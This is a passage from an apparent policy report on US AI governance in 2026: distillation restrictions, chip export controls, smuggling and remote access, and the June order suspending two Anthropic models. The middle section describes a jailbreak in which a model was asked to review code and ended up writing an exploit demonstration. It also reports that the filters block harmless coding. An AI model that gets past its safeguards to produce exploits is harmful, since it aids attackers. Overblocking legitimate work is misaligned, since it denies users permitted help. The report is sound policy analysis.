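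Critics also accuse the developers of a double standard. Computer Weekly notes that the same American companies are widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. Companies routinely distil their own models, or other companies' models with consent, so people disagree about when distillation becomes illicit (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic defines illicit distillation by its scale, secrecy and lack of authorisation. Almost everyone would agree that using false names and stolen cards is wrong, but that leaves open whether a customer who pays honestly for answers should be free to train on them.

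If distillation spreads dangerous abilities without safeguards, blocking it reduces risk, even if developers also do it to protect their profits. But the restrictions also harm other people. The ownership rule applies equally to a laboratory that builds rival models and to, say, a Chinese-owned firm in Germany that writes software for hospitals. Programmers in China who want Claude for ordinary work are left with resellers, some of which record their conversations and sell them to the laboratories Anthropic is trying to keep out.

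The agencies' advice to alter answers is more troubling. A customer banned by mistake at least knows it and can complain, but one who gets subtly worse answers by mistake may put them into a program or a research paper without ever finding out. A developer could reduce this danger by degrading only the hidden reasoning, or by asking for identification first.

An Economist editorial carried by Mint estimates that the American crackdown on distillation provides a delay of "months, or a year at most". That could be worth having, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban. The editorial also objects to locking foreigners out of American AI, as Washington briefly did with Fable in June, and advises other countries to make sure their businesses can switch to non-American models. Many of the cheapest non-American models are Chinese and open-weight, so an American developer that turns away foreign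 customers may send them to models whose use nobody can restrict.

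## Chip supply: export controls and their enforcement

Anyone who trains or runs a Chinese open-weight model needs chips, and many of the best are American designs. OpenAI can close an account in Shanghai, but it can't control Nvidia's sales to other customers, and a government can. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed how strict the limits are several times, and Chinese companies have found ways to use the chips throughout.

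### Why a developer has so little say

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were together using the equivalent of about 2.9 million at the end of 2025, or roughly 17%. If both companies refused to deal with any supplier that also served China, the supplier would still have many other customers, and a boycott agreed between rivals might break antitrust law. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, which would improve their bargaining position but still give them no authority over other companies, such as a reseller in Singapore.

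Governments can act at a few earlier points in the supply chain, where a handful of firms do work that no others can yet match.

| Stage | Leading firms | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Lithography (printing the circuits) | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Tokyo Electron, among others | Japan |
| Fabrication and advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
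| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Manufacturers have struggled to meet demand for both memory and packaging, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), so a shortage of either can hold back a country that has enough processors.

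American law covers much of this chain, including the parts abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made in other countries with American technology or software. TSMC may therefore need a US licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China. The Commerce Department issues these licences and, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, is solely responsible for enforcing the export rules.

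### What the rules have allowed

The first controls set limits on chip performance. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below those limits, so a year later the US government tightened them and extended them to the overseas branches of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*.

The main measure today is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

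In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The administration formally repealed the rule 18 months later.

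Policy on sales to China itself was just as changeable. Nvidia had built the H20 chip to comply with the limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the administration stopped exports of the chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

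The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule. The bureau, Commerce's export control office, had previously presumed it would refuse such licences. Since January it has considered them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

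On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on how the government had used this discretion. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that Commerce had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

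Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The approvals therefore show how much the government was willing to let through, but they are a poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

By early December the position was roughly as follows.

| Transaction | American rule |
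|---|---|
| H200-class chips to a buyer in China | Licence, decided case by case |
| Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is American and the exporter files reports |
| Advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents substantial computing power to Chinese companies | Licence, decided case by case |

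Export controls can also apply to a finished AI model, as Anthropic discovered in June.

### Smuggling and location checks

Officials who review a licence application have to decide whether the named buyer is what it claims to be. The House committee says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may be fronts for smugglers. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build them into servers and sell the servers, so a server may pass through several countries and companies before anyone diverts it.

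In March, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Reuters reports that authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had sent chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The US government did not put the company on a trade blacklist until November 2026.

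These cases are probably a small part of the traffic. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power to run about a million H100s, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 67,000 chips, if an eight-chip server costs $300,000.

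Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling did happen and that no single company could stop it, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. By then he had resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed and returned to his job 11 days later.

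Verifying the location of chips would make diversion harder to hide. One method is to time a chip's replies to a server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of its request, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or a smuggler could leave another device behind to reply in its place. A smuggled chip may also stop replying, which would alert the authorities only after the chip had gone.

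Nvidia already has software for this, called Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose to install. On 30 November it announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites in person and that the tool monitors over 100,000 processors, around 1% of the Nvidia chips in use, judging by Stanford HAI's totals. A chipmaker can evidently do a fair amount of enforcement on its own, though Nvidia imposed this requirement only after a scandal and with legislation on the way.

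### Renting instead of buying

Location checks don't help when a Chinese laboratory uses a chip over the internet, because the chip is where it should be. Export law mostly covers goods that cross a border, and no goods cross one when an engineer in Beijing logs in to a data centre in Malaysia.

The diffusion rule tried to close this gap indirectly. As the National Law Review explains, it put the weights of certain AI models under export control and presumed that some cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to illegal exports of those weights. The gap reopened when Commerce abandoned the rule, and data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore.

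ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI computing power abroad, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s, or about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Chips rented abroad provide a third of the computing power that China could use to train the most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips for six of their leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

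The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November, regulates the rental of computing power by controlling the supply of chips. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres which share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two linked buildings.

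The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that starts renting above the limit to a Chinese company needs its own licence, and operators that were doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Operators will have to know more about their clients than most do now. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to find out who their customers' customers are, information that existing contracts may not entitle them to request.

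Several gaps remain. ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent chips in Virginia, though it expects Commerce to clarify this. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but a firm could later use the same chips to train a language model. A laboratory could also rent 700 H100s from each of a dozen unconnected sites. These would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, which needs thousands of closely linked chips, but would work well for answering customers' questions. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to do something similar, training their models at home and running them overseas.

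The rule also does not stop a Brazilian company from running a downloaded Chinese model on its own American chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread in this way.

Early signs suggest that the rule matters. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since it came out. But Commerce has not said what it will consider when reviewing applications, and ChinaTalk doubts the department's will to enforce the rule, given that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers the most likely outcome to be one between bargaining the controls away to China and enforcing them rigorously.

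### The three bills in Congress

The Commerce Department can reverse its own rules, as it did after three months with the H20 chip, but Congress is close to making some of them law. Negotiators have attached three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
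| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking tools, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying American controls to their companies |
| Chip Security Act | Direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. His was the last agreement needed, as House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The bills are not yet law because both chambers still have to pass the whole defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

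The OVERWATCH Act has changed since its introduction in the House, where a committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. That version gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president can veto a joint resolution, so this power would rarely stop a sale that the president wanted. A fixed 18-month ban would be much firmer. The House has also passed a separate Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce license remote access and give the November rule a stronger legal basis. Morrison Foerster thinks some of that rule's claims about earlier rental deals could be challenged.

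### Why allies have to take part

If American firms alone stopped selling chipmaking tools to China, their Dutch and Japanese competitors could take the business. ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China this year. Its machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing would gradually disable equipment that China already owns. The MATCH Act originally contained such a ban, but negotiators have softened it so that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools.

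The United States uses the November rule to threaten foreign companies and governments. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. But American officials can't search a warehouse in Johor or audit a Malaysian power bill without local help. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such records are useful because an operator can hide its customers more easily than the power its chips draw.

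The controls also burden allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. As such burdens accumulate, friendly governments have more reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

### How much computing power each side has

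Estimates put American AI computing power at about five to sixteen times China's. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's newer data on chip ownership to put China's share at around 11%, measured by electrical power. That measure probably overstates China's share, because less efficient chips use more power for the same work.

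80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the figure of sixteen to one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the same ratio to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as an estimate of computing power for training alone. The gap between the two countries can be wider in training than in total capacity, because a company with few chips and many users must use much of its capacity to answer them.

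Rented chips complicate these figures, because a cluster in Malaysia that Alibaba rents is attributed to Malaysia when chips are counted by location and to its owner, not Alibaba, when they are counted by ownership. Before the November rule, the Russian site ServerNews reported a forecast that China's remote access would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Estimates of China's total supply differ widely. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that it should reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, with about 23% coming from abroad, according to the Institute for Progress. ChinaTalk's numbers imply a total of about 6 million. By either estimate, the 879,000 chips that Commerce approved would have been a substantial addition.

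### Whether the controls slow China

According to 80,000 Hours' figures, Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead.

A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each would be worth a little over three months. If China lost all its rented computing power, which is a third of what it can use for frontier training, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24 and the lead before any distillation would grow by about two months. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule buys about six months. Six months is plausible only if one also counts the capacity that China would have rented in future, and if Commerce enforces the rule.

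Other evidence suggests the same thing. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that several Chinese laboratories are extending the time between releases from six months to a year or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. The distillation crackdown also contributes to the delay, so chips don't account for all of it.

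Opponents reply that controls push China to do without American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them that way. He sees the same thing happening at Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei has also said its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

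This is evidence that Chinese supply is growing, but weaker evidence that the controls caused the growth. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before 2022, and would probably have supported Huawei without the controls. A count of chips is also a poor measure of their quality and of how well they work together in a large cluster. Still, a guaranteed home market must help Huawei, and every sale Nvidia loses leaves it less money for research. Controls on chips give China a reason to build its own factories, but controls on tools make those factories harder to build, which answers part of the objection.

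The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. The controls can hold China back for the next two years and also leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research by 2027 or 2028 will care most about the near-term delay. If progress is slower, the satellite precedent should worry supporters of the controls much more.

### What the companies want

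Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, where it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Last year it helped to strip the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, and Senator Jim Banks, who wrote it, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it. Nvidia also opposed compulsory location checks, and the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms in the current bills "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia now promotes its own tracking software.

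Frontier developers, unlike chipmakers, mostly have an interest in export controls. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba are available to American buyers, and Chinese laboratories with less computing power are weaker competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also makes a safety argument for the controls. He says democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. The argument is sound if American companies use the extra time to slow down. If they use it to extend their lead, the controls will have done more to help the companies than to reduce the risk.

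In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes hearing similar arguments on a trip to Washington. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks that anxiety about China drives the demand for a bigger lead more than any measured gap does, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

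## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models: a government stops a release

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which it also uses to license chip sales to China, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the American company's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

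### From a voluntary review to a binding order

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit powerful models for government testing. He had called off a signing ceremony in May because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The final order cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

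The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer could choose together with officials. The order stated that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorised a mandatory licence.

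Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. The two share one underlying model, but Anthropic made only Fable 5, which has stronger filters, available to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had moved quickly, since less than three months earlier it had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable.

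In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. After thousands of hours of searching, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

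Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Commerce gave no details of its security concern. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled both models late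 that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks training a new filter with the government's help. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

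The settlement also covers future models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on later models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes earlier government access to its models and safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for official testing. These promises probably matter more than the filter, which deals mainly with one technique. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

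### How export law can reach a conversation with a model

The government has not published the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers under a 2018 statute. These rules cover goods and "technology", defined as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague in the same office is legally exporting it to India. Permanent residents are normally exempt, but Anthropic described the order as applying to "any foreign national", without mentioning this exemption.

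Commerce usually needs time to write a new rule and take public comments on it, but it can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It is less clear which part of an AI model the law can control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| What Commerce might control | How well export law fits | Who would lose access |
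|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because the weights are themselves technology | Foreign employees who work with them, but not ordinary users, who never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled tool | Foreign users who could get such answers past the filters |
| Any use of the model | Doubtfully, because the rules have not traditionally covered foreign use of software on American servers | Every foreign user |

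The order, as Anthropic describes it, went as far as the last row of the table. The best argument for going that far starts from the second row. An article in Just Security points out that a foreign government does not need a model's weights if it can get the help it wants, such as code for a missile guidance system, through an ordinary account. Commerce could therefore argue that it had to stop all foreign use because Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous uses. But that argument depends on how good the filters were, which the two sides disputed. The House of Representatives evidently doubted that existing law covered remote use, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

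### Why Americans lost access as well

The order targeted foreigners, but it became a ban for everyone because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking all foreign internet addresses would have shut out an American working in Berlin and let in a German student in Ohio.

Employees were a further difficulty because, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, some of the people who built and maintain these models are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein adds that a control on the weights alone could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

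With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have asked customers for passports, though many would have left. Mythos 5 was easier to restore because its users were a small set of known organisations, which officials could approve one group at a time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, which would also make the next order easier for the government to issue.

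### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate before turning to export controls.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same exploit demonstration.

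Anthropic's filters are deliberately cautious and block some harmless requests, so a user can bypass them without getting anything dangerous. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers bypassed the filters and got only ordinary defensive work.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said such information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

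The case for the order rests only partly on what Amazon's researchers found. A successful jailbreak shows that someone can get past the filters, and officials could not know within hours how much further the same method would go. The model behind the filters could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A short interruption could therefore be justified to allow time to investigate, and a company losing customers every day is badly placed to decide how long an investigation should take.

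The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the researchers had demonstrated. It is much harder to judge whether officials were right to act before they knew more, because the government has never published its evidence. The motive is also disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a rival explanation, that Anthropic had shared powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

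Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure, although a method that needs only a simple request might score high for ease of use. An agreed scale would have given both sides a common basis for their argument in June. The scale would be more credible if people outside the companies helped set the scores.

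### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave a small group of partners a preview and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

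| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 series |
| What the government did | Issued a binding order | Made a request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Who had access during the restriction | At first nobody outside the company; from 26 June, some American organisations with Mythos 5 | A small group of partners |
| How long it lasted | 19 days for Fable 5 | 12 days until approval |

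OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new model, whereas Anthropic's lost one they had already started using. This difference is a good reason to review models before release. A developer can limit a release by itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. But in OpenAI's case, the government decided that the release should be limited and when the limit should end.

According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, but considered it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. The Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. It would have been hard to refuse a request from a government that had just shut down a rival's best model. But in September Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the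 process productive.

### What the order could and could not reach

No company could have done what Commerce did on 12 June. Amazon could report the jailbreak and stop offering Fable 5 through its own cloud service, but it had no power over Anthropic's app or the versions that Google and Microsoft hosted. A competitor had even less power. The government could overrule a developer that disagreed and make it withdraw a product within hours. It could also have applied the same restriction to every American developer, so that none lost customers to another by being careful, but in June it restricted only Anthropic.

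That power is largely limited to models that a company under American control still hosts. Commerce could cut off a Frankfurt bank's access to Fable 5 in an evening. It could not do the same with a Chinese open-weight model, because the bank may have its own copy and the developer is outside American jurisdiction. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on such models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one chokepoint, but restricting them takes months or years to have much effect.

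If Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit, as Anthropic's tests indicated, the order denied foreign attackers nothing that Amazon's report had demonstrated. It may still have denied them whatever a wider jailbreak of Fable 5 would have unlocked. That benefit would have been temporary, because open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. As written, the order let an American criminal use Fable 5 but barred a British hospital's security team. It stopped the criminal only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

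Users in allied countries lost access to a commercial service because of a decision that neither they nor their governments had any part in. The June executive order could make this dependence on American decisions routine, because American officials would see new models first and help choose the other early users. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes these decisions moving out of open politics. A foreign company that builds its software on an American model now has to plan for the possibility that the US government will cut off access.

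An article in War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable interruption pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models. American developers' own sales bans may have the same effect. Nineteen days is too short for many customers to change suppliers, but the risk of another interruption matters to anyone choosing a supplier for the next five years. A government could therefore weaken this power by using it often.

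### A licensing system without a licensing law

Many critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and most of the objections concern how the government used that power. Anthropic supported such a power in its statement on the evening of the order, though it wanted Congress to define the process. The Center for American Progress, which is highly critical of the administration, concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

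Developers had no published standard to follow. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but points out that export rules have long set public thresholds for features such as encryption key length and computer hardware performance. Nvidia can calculate from a chip's specifications whether selling it to China requires a licence. Anthropic had no comparable figure to check before it released Fable 5. An AI threshold would be harder to write, because hacking ability depends on many skills and on how a tester draws them out. But officials could publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

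Critics also accused the government of singling Anthropic out. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported suspicions that officials were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The later request to OpenAI weakens that explanation somewhat, since officials were evidently worried about more than one developer's models. Anthropic was still treated differently, because it received an order after its launch rather than a request beforehand.

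The legal objection is that Congress never created a licensing system for AI models. According to another article in Just Security, the June executive order names no statute that could support compulsory licences, and courts would quickly block any attempt to impose them without statutory authority. Commerce, however, had that authority under export law, so it could impose by letter a restriction that the executive order could not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system.

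*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare on 13 October, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had already made the argument in August, in the Center for American Progress article. The term accurately describes the pressure on developers, though no general rule forbids them to release a model without approval. A company that skips the review risks Commerce acting afterwards. Under an ordinary licensing law, it would at least know what it had to submit, how long the government had to answer, and how to appeal.

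Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

The White House finished the framework by the start of August. On 4 August officials told a handful of technology companies that the government would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry feared that developers left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place.

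The administration had also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models while officials carried out the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this but argues there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

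The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It also reached an agreement with the group that month. But in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and the framework remained unpublished.

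## Slowing development: OpenAI's pause and the proposed agreement among competitors

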